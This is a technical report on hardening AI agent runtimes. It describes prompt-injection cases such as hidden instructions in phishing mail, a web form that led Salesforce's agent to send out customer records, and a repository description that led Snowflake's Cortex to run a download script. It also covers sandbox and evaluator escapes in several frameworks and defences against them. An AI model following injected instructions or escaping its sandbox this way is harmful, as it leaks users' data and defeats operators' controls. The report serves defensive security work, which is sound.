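# Hardening AI agent runtimes against attackers who control model output

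## How model output becomes action in an agent runtime

An AI agent consists of a large language model, which produces only text, and a program called the agent runtime, which acts on that text. The runtime picks out the requests for action, carries them out with its own access to files, networks and accounts, and returns the results to the model. Companies use agents to write software, query databases and answer customers.

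Hardening a runtime means building it to stay safe when an attacker controls the model's output. This is necessary because agents read material from strangers, and that material can steer what the model writes next. Most of the techniques come from older branches of computer security, which has long dealt with programs that take untrusted input. In an agent, though, the untrusted text comes from the model, a component inside the system whose output the rest of the program is built to carry out.

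In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that people install on their own machines. They describe the runtime as privileged software, a long-lived process that takes in untrusted input and emits privileged actions. Input passes through a prompt builder, a parser, a dispatcher that selects tools, a permission check and several other parts before it leads to an action. All of these parts run with the agent's full privileges, so a fault in any one can affect everything the agent has access to. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories concerning the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

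### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as OpenAI built it into Codex CLI, its coding agent. A constructed example shows the same steps in a plainer setting. An imaginary online shop runs an agent that answers customers' mail. The agent has nine tools, a tool being a function that the runtime lets the model call with arguments the model chooses: `read_mail`, `search_orders`, `issue_refund`, `run_python`, `run_shell`, `read_file`, `write_file`, `http_get` and `send_mail`. The runtime is a Python program on one server, under one operating-system account, and that account holds the database password, the key to the payment service and the login for the mailbox. When a customer's message arrives, the turn runs like this:

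1. The runtime assembles the prompt: the shop's standing instructions, a list of the tools with their parameters, and a request to deal with the new message.
2. The model generates text. In Bolin's account this is either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Here it is a call to `read_mail`. In Codex such a call arrives as a small record holding the tool's name, an identifier and the arguments, written in JSON, a text format for structured data.
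3. The runtime parses the record, finds the function that goes with the name and passes it the arguments.
4. The function runs and fetches the mail, in which the customer complains that a parcel never came.
5. The runtime appends the call and its result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may now call `search_orders`, then `issue_refund`, then `send_mail`, until it writes a closing message with no tool call in it.

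In Codex, each new prompt in the agent loop begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an email from a stranger that enters at the first model call is still in the prompt at the fortieth. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter equivalent, which may well keep the gist of the email.

In the third step, the runtime acts on the model's text. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) designed *Agentao*, a runtime for agents on local machines, to treat model output as a proposal that the host program must authorise before execution. In a runtime that executes any output it can parse, the model's output alone determines what runs, so anyone who can influence the model can influence what runs.

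### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker is the person using the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies a web page, document or message that the agent later processes. The shop's agent is exposed to indirect injection every time it opens an email.

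Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but lacks its remedy. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database never parses a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far, with no internal distinction between data and instructions. Codex does attach a role to each item in its prompt, and the model is meant to give the system's text more weight than the user's. But this weighting is only a tendency of the model, and David C counts training of this sort among the attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He doubts that anyone will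 ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

In a harmless trial, Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two current assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question school algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from it. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

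Criminals are already trying the same thing with email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed phishing emails containing hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant as well as the usual bait for the human. In one case, hidden text in an invoice told the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, which was to change the vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the main campaign it analysed was, so the report shows that attackers use the method but not how often it works.

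### The working assumption about the attacker

Hardening designs are based on the assumption that the attacker can choose every character of the model's output, including tool names, arguments, generated code and the final message, but has not yet compromised the runtime, its operating system or the operator's configuration.

A reason to assume that an attacker controls the model's output is that nobody has found a way to bound the attacker's influence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks, tuned to each defence, got past twelve recent defences against injection and jailbreaks. The assumption does overstate what most injections achieve, since an attacker who mails the shop can influence the model's text without dictating it, and a well-trained model will ignore many attempts.

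Training helps models resist prompt injection, up to a point. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers in Waterloo, Zhejiang and Stockholm retrained small models on successful attacks. Off-the-shelf injections then worked less than half a per cent of the time on average in a public test bed. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. The team also found that a larger collection of training attacks can produce a weaker agent. One attack tool supplied 7,132 working attacks and another supplied 4,282. Fresh attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller set. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the pattern held in three of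 the four set-ups. The researchers partly attribute it to the larger set consisting mostly of a few tricks reworded many times.

The best evidence that agents can resist hijacking comes from a test Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", which approves or blocks actions in place of a person. According to Willison, the outside testers ran 72 injection scenarios that they had not shared with Anthropic, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its recent models. This is a strong result, and current agents should no longer be described as trivially easy to hijack.

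It does not remove the need for the assumption. If the 720 attempts were independent, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) would put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, an attacker who sends the shop 500 independent mails has nearly a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and attackers choose theirs after studying the defence. Willison asked for more independent confirmation when the figures appeared in August 2026. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have an attack on the same mode that works 80 per cent of the time.

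Formal work models the attacker in much the same way. Dongol's attacker decides which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. The resulting calls can have arguments computed from anything in the agent's memory, including secrets, but the attacker cannot tamper with the monitor that checks each call. *Kairos* (2026), which presents the design of such a monitor, also assumes that the attacker knows the system and the operator's policy. The working assumption is stricter than Dongol's in one respect, because an attacker who picks every character of the model's output can make the model decide when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's replies. Dongol excludes this case.

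Assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output also makes a runtime easier to review, because the reviewer doesn't have to guess how persuasive a given email might be to the model. A runtime that withstands a hostile model also withstands a mistaken one. The drawback is that some designs that would have worked well with an obedient model fail review, and the agent loses the capabilities they would have provided.

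### Terms

A few terms from computer security recur in every design choice, and the shop's agent supplies an example of most of them.

An interpreter is any component that treats data as instructions. Python's `eval` function, for example, runs any expression it is given as text, so it returns 5 for "2 + 3". Shells, template engines and database query parsers are also interpreters. A sink is the place in the code where a model-chosen value takes effect, such as the line in `send_mail` that passes the recipient's address to the mail server.

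A component's authority is everything it may read, change or contact. The shop runtime's authority includes the payment key even while it is only reading mail, because the process always holds the key. A capability is a specific grant of authority that a program must hold to act. If a function's only access to the disk is write access to the drafts directory, it can damage drafts but no other files.

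The attack surface is all the code that an attacker's input can reach. For the shop's agent, it includes the JSON parser, the nine tools and every library those tools pass arguments to. Deleting `run_shell` shrinks the attack surface by removing the shell and every program the shell can start. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a protection to hold. If the shop caps refunds at 100 euros, that base includes the code that compares the amount with the cap, the storage that holds the cap and the operating system that both depend on.

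The trusted computing base is easy to underestimate. Codex's instructions to its model describe a sandbox, an environment that limits what code inside it can read, change or contact. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits, and each one adds its author's code to the trusted computing base.

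### Unintended code and misused permissions

Hardening has to address two risks. An attacker who controls model output might use it to run code that nobody intended, or to misuse actions that the agent is permitted to take.

Familiar programming faults can make a runtime execute code unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a parser that evaluates an argument from the model instead of just reading it, and a loader that rebuilds program objects from a downloaded file in a format that can carry code. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, has had flaws of this kind. Chhabra and colleagues describe a database version, in which injected text leads the model to write SQL that performs forbidden operations. An engineer can often find out whether a runtime has such a flaw by checking the source code for a path from the model's text to an interpreter.

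An attacker can misuse a tool even when its code has no fault. Suppose the model, following instructions in an email, calls `issue_refund` with a real order number and the full price. The call parses, the types are right, and the function does what its author meant, but the shop loses the money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* quotes an Ox Security researcher: "The agent already has the permissions it needs." Ox examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do) it flagged as suspicious, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and none relied on code that runs at installation or import. These figures cover only the flagged skills, so they describe how attackers work but not how common the attacks are.

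Solving one problem does not solve the other. *Kairos* points out that isolation limits where an agent's effects can reach, but not what the agent does with the access it has. An essay published by O'Reilly makes the converse point that permission checks govern what an agent may reach, but code that the agent writes and runs still needs its own containment. The two problems also interact, because code running inside the shop's process can read the payment key and call the payment service directly. An attacker who can run arbitrary code there can therefore bypass a refund cap inside `issue_refund`.

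Researchers have paid far more attention to how hostile text enters an agent than to what it can do afterwards. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66 per cent dealt with the input side, mainly prompt injection and jailbreaks. Four papers (4.7 per cent) dealt with tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes.

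### Tracing each argument to its sink

A reviewer can find both kinds of problem by following every value the model can choose until it takes effect. Wherever data crosses into a more trusted part of the runtime, Zhang and colleagues ask what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between them.

In this first, careless version, `search_orders` accepts a free-text search term, which the model writes inside a JSON record. The JSON parser correctly turns the term into an ordinary string without changing its content, so it provides no protection. The dispatcher passes the string to the function, which pastes it into the text of an SQL command. The database then parses the whole command, including any SQL the attacker put in the search term. The data that crosses from the model to the database is the entire search term, the privileged operation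 is whatever the database account permits, and the component to repair is the line that builds the command.

The same exercise for all nine tools gives the following picture of the agent before hardening.

| Tool | Argument the model chooses | Interpreter reached | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | message number | none in the runtime; the text returned goes to the model | opens other customers' mail; brings in more hostile text |
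| `search_orders` | search term | database query parser | reads or alters every customer's records |
| `issue_refund` | order number, amount | none | pays out the shop's money |
| `run_python` | program text | Python | anything the server account can do, including use of its keys |
| `run_shell` | command line | shell, then any installed program | the same, with every installed program as a ready-made tool |
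| `read_file` | path | file-path resolution | reveals passwords and keys stored on disk |
| `write_file` | path, content | file-path resolution; later, whatever program loads the file | replaces the runtime's own code |
| `http_get` | web address | address parser and web client | sends data out inside the address; reaches internal services |
| `send_mail` | recipient, subject, body | the recipient's mail program | sends customer data to anyone; commits fraud in the shop's name |

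Teams should address the rows in order of severity, using the last column. The O'Reilly essay likewise recommends sorting an agent's actions by the worst that could happen if one fired wrongly. `issue_refund` therefore ranks near the top, even though it reaches no interpreter.

`write_file` is the tool that reviewers most easily misjudge, because nothing has run when the call returns. If the path leads to a Python file that the runtime imports at its next start, the attacker's text can run as code hours later, with no tool call to show when it ran. A trace therefore has to continue past the function's return to every program that will read the file.

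Some sinks are not part of any tool. The model's output includes the name of the tool to call, and if the dispatcher looks that name up among all the functions in the program instead of the shop's fixed list of nine tools, the model can call any of those functions. The model's closing message appears on a screen, where a web page may render it as formatted text with links and images. Zhang and colleagues also count log lines and error messages as sinks, since either can leak a password.

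Software can do part of this tracing. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two standard code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested them on 217 advisories published after the rules were final. With the rules, Semgrep found 66.8 per cent of the flaws, up from 21.7 per cent, and CodeQL found 75.1 per cent, up from 13.8 per cent. CodeQL still missed a quarter of the known flaws, and on live code the rules raised so many false alarms that people had to sort through the results by hand. For an agent with nine tools, a table filled in by someone who has read the code still works better.

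### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The table covers each tool separately, so it doesn't show the danger that comes from combining them. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send out the private data, even if none of the tools is defective.

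Dongol gives a minimal example in which Alice asks her agent to look up her account number, read an email and show her a summary. This task doesn't require sending data anywhere, but the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an address with the account number in it. If the agent complies, whoever runs the server at that address can read the number from the request. The task didn't need the web tool, which is a good reason to distrust tools that an agent holds only for convenience.

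The pattern has occurred in commercial products. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. They planted instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent sent customer records to an outside server. According to the O'Reilly essay, the researchers had bought the server's domain for about five dollars after its registration lapsed, and the domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations.

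Outward channels are easy to overlook. They include requests to outside services, images that a program loads from a web address, and links that a person might click. Willison describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. Those messages could contain images hosted on an attacker's server, which the user's mail program contacted when the user opened the message.

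Willison advises removing one of the three elements and considers the outward channel the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still distort an answer in that mode. Removing the channel also doesn't prevent harm that requires no stolen data. For example, a hostile email can cause a fraudulent refund if the agent can call `issue_refund`.

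The shop's agent has all three elements several times over. `read_mail` alone supplies untrusted content and private data, and `http_get`, `send_mail`, `run_python` and `run_shell` can all send data out. The shop could remove most of these tools, but the agent must still be able to reply to customers because that is its job. Restricting `send_mail` to the sender of the original message would not close the channel, because the sender may be the attacker.

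For the private data, David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the shop's agent handles a customer's message, `search_orders` should therefore return only that customer's orders. An attacker who dictates every word of the reply then learns only their own order history, provided the shop has better proof of who is writing than the sender's address. That address can be faked, as in the phishing sample that Barracuda analysed, where the "From" line showed the recipient's own address.

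## Replacing evaluators and shell strings in the agent's own code

Two of the shop's nine tools, `run_python` and `run_shell`, exist to run what the model writes. `search_orders` does not, but its careless version also passed the model's text to an interpreter. Accidental evaluators like this are the best place to start hardening. The tool never needed to interpret the model's text, so the interpreter can be removed without the agent losing any functionality.

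### How ordinary code becomes an evaluator

Most accidental evaluators come from joining strings. A programmer builds a filter, query or command as text, inserts the model's value, and passes the result to a component that parses the whole string. The component can't distinguish the model's value from the text the programmer wrote.

Templates are a security risk when the model's text is used as the template rather than as a value inserted into one. Filling the fixed template `Dear {{ name }}` with "Ada" only inserts the name, but if the model writes the template, the engine evaluates whatever is between the braces. According to Pillar Security, the workflow automation platform n8n runs such expressions as JavaScript on the server. Pillar's researchers found ways to escape the sandbox around them.

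A deserialiser rebuilds a program's objects from stored text or bytes. JSON yields only plain values such as strings, numbers and lists. Richer formats can name a class to construct, so whoever wrote the file can influence which code runs when the program loads it. LangSmith, a service for developers who build agents with the LangChain framework, lets them download prompts from a shared hub. *CVE-2026-45134*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source flaws, describes how the download methods rebuilt LangChain objects from a stranger's public prompt just as they did from a prompt belonging to the user's own organisation.

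Query parameters protect against SQL injection, but they can only stand for values, not column names or sort directions. If the model may choose how to sort orders, the runtime should map "newest" and "cheapest" to two fixed pieces of SQL and reject any other input. Injection flaws can also occur outside the code for the agent's tools. For example, afadeev's survey of this year's flaws in agent frameworks lists an SQL injection in the part of LangGraph that saves an agent's state between steps, which wouldn't appear in a table of the agent's tools.

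A runtime can also load code by name. Semantic Kernel's Python library, for example, can load the steps of a workflow by module name. Its developers had added a list of permitted module prefixes but left it off unless a user configured it. A later change permitted only the library's own modules by default.

A reviewer can find many of these places by searching the source code for functions that evaluate text. In Python, the search covers `eval`, `exec`, `pickle.loads`, dynamic imports, calls that start a program with `shell=True`, and SQL or templates assembled from variables. Each hit is a possible sink, and the reviewer can trace its input back to see whether it comes from the model.

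### The Semantic Kernel search filter

One such flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected the Python version of Semantic Kernel. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), is dated 19 February 2026 and lists the flaw's severity as 10, the highest possible. In May, Microsoft published a detailed account of how its researchers built a hotel-finding agent and used a single prompt to make it start a program on the computer it ran on.

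The agent kept its hotel records in the framework's in-memory store and gave the model one function, `search_hotels`, which took a city as its argument. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the function with "Paris". The framework then filtered the hotels by city before ranking them by similarity. It built the filter as the text of a small unnamed Python function, `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, and passed that text to `eval`. The framework didn't check the city for quotation marks, so a value containing one could end the string early, and Python would read the rest as code.

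The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and put three defences around the call to `eval`:

- A validator parsed the line into a syntax tree, a structured form with one node for each operation, name or constant, and rejected anything that wasn't a lambda.
- The validator then looked through the tree for names on a blocklist, such as `eval`, `open` and `__import__`.
- Python ran the surviving line with its built-in functions removed.

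All three defenses failed. Requiring a lambda constrained only the outer shape of the line, since a lambda can contain any expression. The blocklist lacked several names the attack used. Removing the built-ins made no difference, because the attack began from an ordinary Python value and reached everything else from there. Microsoft also found that the validator never examined access by square brackets, which can be another way to reach a forbidden name, though the attack hadn't needed it.

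Microsoft describes a fix in four layers. The filter now accepts only listed node types, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literals. The lambda may call only listed functions, and the only bare name it may use is its own parameter, `x` in the example. The remaining layer is still a blocklist of attributes that lead from an object to its class and beyond.

Two other sources describe a narrower repair. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, a security vendor's reading of that change, also describes an added blocklist and mentions no allowlist. The accounts may describe different stages of the work. All give 1.39.4 as the first repaired version, but a team that relies on the filter should read the validator code in its installed version.

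The allowlists address code execution, but they still permit Boolean logic. If the framework still pastes the value into the filter text, a hostile value can close the quotation mark and add a condition that is always true, and the filter then returns every record. That hardly matters for hotels, but in a shop the same filter might keep one customer from seeing another's orders.

The hotel search needed no expression at all. A programmer could have written the comparison as ordinary code:

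```python
def in_city(hotel):
    return hotel.city == city
```

Here `city` is a variable, and Python compares its content without parsing it. A city name containing quotation marks and Python code matches no hotel. This version needs no validator and is shorter than the one that failed.

The same Microsoft account covers CVE-2026-25592, in which a file-transfer helper had become a tool by mistake.

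### Why blocklists fail in Python and JavaScript

In Python every value is an object, and its attributes refer to other objects. An expression can use them to get from a number to its class, from that class to the base class `object`, and from `object` to the other classes in the process. In any ordinary Python program, at least one of those classes can be used to open files or load modules. An expression that starts from a harmless constant can therefore reach the operating system without an import statement or a built-in function.

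Python objects form a graph linked by attribute names. A blocklist removes some of the links, and it works only if the attacker can't reach any dangerous function from any value they can write. Its author has to know the whole graph, which changes with every Python release and every library the program imports. An allowlist that excludes all attribute access gives the attacker no links to follow, so its author doesn't need to know the graph.

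Validators can also miss forbidden names because they inspect the text of a program before it runs. A program can assemble such a name from harmless pieces at run time, so the name never appears in the syntax tree. The code tool in PraisonAI, an agent framework, was advertised as having three layers of defence much like Semantic Kernel's. GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) reports that only two were active by default. An attacker could defeat both by building names at run time and having Python's string-formatting function look them up.

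OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) reports that string formatting also defeated asteval, a library that evaluates Python expressions with its own code instead of Python's `eval`. An evaluator that walks the syntax tree is an improvement, but if it handles ordinary Python objects, an expression can still follow their attributes to the rest of the object graph. In September 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) recorded an escape from the local Python executor in smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing code. The escape was possible because the executor did not fully check Python's special attributes, and an attacker needed a prompt injection to exploit it.

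JavaScript has the same problem because its objects inherit from one another through a chain of prototypes that a program can climb. n8n's sandbox relied on a denylist of dangerous properties. Terrarium, a sandbox for model-written code from the AI company Cohere, runs Python inside a JavaScript program using Pyodide, a build of Python for WebAssembly (a portable format for isolated code). The Hacker News (2026) reports that code in Terrarium could climb the prototype chain and run commands with full administrator rights in the host process. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes a simpler failure in mcp-run-python, which also uses Pyodide and let any code it ran use the bridge from Python to JavaScript.

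These cases don't give a failure rate, because a blocklist that works produces no advisory. But the products come from unrelated teams, most of which had built defences against escape, and attackers still bypassed the blocklists with variations on the same idea.

### One price filter, four ways

Suppose the shop wants its agent to find a customer's orders between 20 and 50 euros. The table lists four reasonable designs, from strongest to weakest.

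| Design | What the model writes | What processes it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed function call | `min_price: 20, max_price: 50` | a comparison of numbers in the shop's code |
| Small expression language | `price >= 20 and price <= 50` | a short evaluator that knows only comparisons and boolean logic |
| Purpose-built interpreter | `[o for o in orders() if 20 <= o.price <= 50]` | an interpreter made for untrusted code, with `orders` as its only outside function |
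| Filtered Python | the same line | Python itself, after a validator has approved the text |

With the typed call, the model supplies two numbers instead of an expression. The runtime checks them and passes them to the database as parameters. The runtime also adds the customer's identity, so that value never comes from the model.

Numeric limits can fail on NaN ("not a number"), a special value that Python's standard JSON parser accepts. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a blocklist check that rejects prices above 10,000 lets it through. An allowlist check that accepts only prices from 0 to 10,000 blocks it.

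Typed calls become awkward when users want combinations that nobody planned for, such as orders that are over 50 euros or still undelivered. A small expression language covers these. The shop's version might have three field names (`price`, `status` and `date`), constants, comparisons, and the words `and`, `or` and `not`. It has no attribute access, function calls, loops or imports. Without loops, every expression finishes, and a length limit bounds the work of evaluating it. The runtime still restricts the search to the customer's own orders before it applies the expression, because an attacker can write a condition that every order meets.

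AWS Labs' *Coverage for mcp/mission/predicate.py* (2026) shows a working system in which operators write a short Python expression to state when an agent's mission has met a criterion. The programmers treat the expression as untrusted because the JSON that carries it passes through several systems and is stored on disk. Their code parses the expression once at the start of a session and checks it against a tight allowlist, so operators see mistakes immediately. It then keeps the resulting tree for later use.

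After the check, the program still has to compute the answer. In IPython, an interactive Python environment, the evaluator's strictest policy evaluates nothing and the one called "dangerous" uses ordinary `eval`, while those in between use a separate function that works through the parsed tree. For the shop's language, such a function could have a handful of cases, one for each permitted node, and raise an error on anything else. The request would then fail if the checker overlooked a node type, whereas the same oversight can run an attacker's code if the shop passes the checked text back to `eval`.

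A team can avoid writing a parser by having the model express each condition as a JSON record with a field, an operator and a value. These records can express the same conditions as parsed expressions, and the runtime checks the field and the operator against two short lists of allowed entries.

### Interpreters built for untrusted code

Some tasks need loops and intermediate results, so the model has to write a program. A purpose-built interpreter runs such programs in a language that has no dangerous features of its own, and the host program adds a few chosen functions. CaMeL, a research design that tracks where each value in a plan came from, depends on this kind of interpreter.

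A current example with a public security record is Monty, from the company Pydantic. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, relays Pydantic's description of it as a subset of Python, implemented in Rust, that starts in a few microseconds where a container would take hundreds of milliseconds. A list in Monty is Monty's own data structure, not a Python object belonging to the host, so following links from it leads only to things that Monty's programmers put there.

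In the price filter, the shop would supply `orders` as an outside function. When the model's program calls it, Monty pauses and passes the request to the host, which can inspect the arguments before it answers. According to Pydantic's (2026) package description of version 1.7.0, published in November, the host can also share an object by listing the attributes and methods that the program may use. The host can limit how long the program runs and how many requests it makes.

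Each outside function is still a tool, with its own arguments and sinks. If `orders` pastes a search term into a SQL query, Monty does not prevent the injection.

Monty's own code is part of the trusted computing base, and it has failed once in public. In April 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty and read a secret. According to Pydantic's postmortem, about 650 IP addresses sent almost 1.5 million requests, and Owen Kwan of Veria Labs obtained the secret in less than 48 hours. A second researcher received $300 for finding a weakness in the virtual file system that didn't expose the secret.

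The escape combined two mistakes. Monty has a garbage collector, which follows references from a set of starting points and frees any object it can't reach. The starting points left out lists that were being sorted, so the collector could free such a list too early and the attacker's data could take its place in memory. Rust's compiler normally prevents errors like this. But Pydantic had written a small part of the object store in "unsafe" Rust, where programmers are responsible for memory safety, and its written justification for that code didn't account for a faulty collector. Pydantic believes that without the unsafe code, the collector's mistake would almost certainly have caused only crashes or wrong results.

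Pydantic corrected the starting set in version 0.0.16 and re-examined the remaining unsafe code. It acknowledged that the collector's design still allowed a starting point to be missed. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that a second bounty round, which opened at the end of May, ended with no escape, though participants found crashes and gaps in the resource limits. Pydantic then announced a third round for August, with up to $20,000 on offer.

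This record is better than that of the filtered evaluators, but it is short. The number of requests is weak evidence of the attackers' skill, and a quiet second round could mean either that the sandbox is strong or that few strong attackers tried it. Monty's openness is an advantage because outsiders can read exactly what went wrong and judge the repair.

Monty's original appeal was that it ran inside the application's own process, but Pydantic quotes a sponsor of the second round who pointed out that an escape from an embedded interpreter compromises the host. Later versions run the model's code in separate worker processes. Pydantic says it did this because hostile input will always be able to crash the interpreter through memory errors, and a crash now takes down only the worker. However, a worker that runs under the shop's account may still be able to read the shop's files. Pydantic also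 offers a version that runs on another machine, so an attacker who escapes gains control of that machine and not the one running the agent.

Filtered Python comes last because it starts with the whole language and tries to remove the dangerous parts. A validator can still be useful in front of a stronger barrier. The source code of Forge, a sandbox for JavaScript, describes its validator as defence in depth and the isolated JavaScript engine behind it as the real security boundary. The validator stops common escape attempts early and gives clearer error messages, and any attack it misses must still escape the engine.

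### Starting programs without a shell

Runtimes also build command lines from values in model output. Suppose the shop has a program, `orders-report`, that takes a maximum price and a customer number and prints the matching orders. The careless way to run it is to build the string `orders-report 50 1182` and pass it to a shell. The shell splits the string at spaces, substitutes variables and treats certain characters as the start of another command. If the customer number comes from model output, it can contain another command, which the shell will run.

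The safer way is to ask the operating system to start the program directly, with its arguments in a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["orders-report", "50", "1182"])
```

When arguments are passed as a list, the caller doesn't invoke a shell. On Linux and macOS, the program receives each item unchanged, so a semicolon in the customer number is just an invalid character. A list gives less protection on Windows, where the arguments travel as one string that the receiving program splits again, and batch files go through the command interpreter even if the caller didn't ask for it.

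Even on Linux, the program still has to interpret its arguments. By convention, it treats an argument that begins with a dash as an option, and the operating system doesn't mark which arguments are options and which are data. Suppose `orders-report` has an option `--all` that prints every customer's orders. If the model supplies `--all` as the customer number, the program receives it unchanged and prints everyone's orders. This is called argument injection. It doesn't require a shell, and it can do much more damage when a program's options write files or start other programs.

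An argument list is therefore weaker than a parameterised query. The database knows that a parameter is a value, while the program has to guess from the first character. The runtime can help in a few ways:

- It can convert each value to its proper type and write it out again. A customer number that has been through an integer check can't be `--all`. The check needs a lower limit as well, because a negative number also begins with a dash.
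- It can attach the value to a named option, as in `--customer=1182`, if the program supports that form.
- It can put a bare `--` before the data, which tells many programs, but not all, that no more options follow.
- It can call a library function in place of the program, which turns the command back into a typed call.

All of this assumes that the runtime chooses the program. In AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's interface for assembling agents, a development version took a program's name and arguments from a web address and ran it. According to afadeev, the developers fixed the flaw before it reached a published package. Passing the arguments as a list would not have prevented the attack, since the attacker could name a shell as the program.

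Some agents keep the shell and approve commands by name, which fails for the same reason as a filtered evaluator. Snowflake's Cortex agent treated `cat`, which prints files, as safe to run without asking the user. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a code repository's description, and Cortex ran a command that began with `cat` but used shell syntax to download and run a script. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison (2026) writes that he has seen lists of approved commands in many agent tools and doesn't trust them at all. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to limit the process from outside. An approved name limits what runs only when the runtime starts that program itself and checks its arguments.

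### What an agent loses when it can't write code

Replacing an accidental evaluator doesn't reduce what the agent can do, but removing `run_python` does. Developers let agents write code because one program can combine many tool calls and return only the result, which keeps the intermediate data out of the prompt.

In a constructed example, a customer asks how much they have spent over forty orders, and `search_orders` returns one order per call. The standing prompt is 3,000 tokens long and each result adds 200. If the agent makes its calls one at a time, it queries the model 41 times, and every query includes all the results so far. The standing prompt accounts for 41 × 3,000 = 123,000 tokens and the results for 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000, for a total of 287,000. An agent that writes a short loop queries the model twice and uses little more than 6,000 tokens. Providers can reuse work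 on the repeated part of a prompt, which lowers the price of making the calls one at a time. Without the loop, the model also has to add the forty numbers itself and may get the sum wrong.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known measurement of the effect on success, compared 17 language models acting through Python code with the same models acting through JSON or plain text. Code raised the success rate by up to 20 per cent. That is the largest gain reported, and the models are several generations old, so the figure is a poor basis for predicting what a current agent would lose. The paper also compares code with no code, whereas an agent that moves from full Python to an interpreter like Monty keeps its loops and variables, and loses mainly libraries and the less common features of the language. It may need extra attempts when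 the model writes Python that the interpreter doesn't support.

An engineer can recover much of the loss by putting the loop in a tool. A function `total_spent`, which takes a start date and an end date, returns the customer's answer in one call, and a colleague can review it before an attacker sends a message. The engineer now does work that the model would have done, and has to anticipate the question. That suits a shop, whose customers mostly ask about parcels and refunds. An agent for data analysts will get questions that nobody has anticipated, so it will probably need to run code written by the model.

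## Removing shells and language runtimes from the execution environment

Even after the shop has dropped `run_python` and `run_shell` and replaced every accidental evaluator its programmers could find, its server still has a shell, a Python interpreter and a few hundred other programs installed. If the programmers missed a flaw, an attacker can use all of those programs. The operator can limit this by running the agent in an environment that contains little else that can be run.

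### What a minimal image leaves out

Operators often deploy agents in containers. A container is a group of processes that share the host's operating-system kernel but have their own view of the file system. It starts from an image, a packaged copy of the files the software needs. Developers usually build the image on a general-purpose base.

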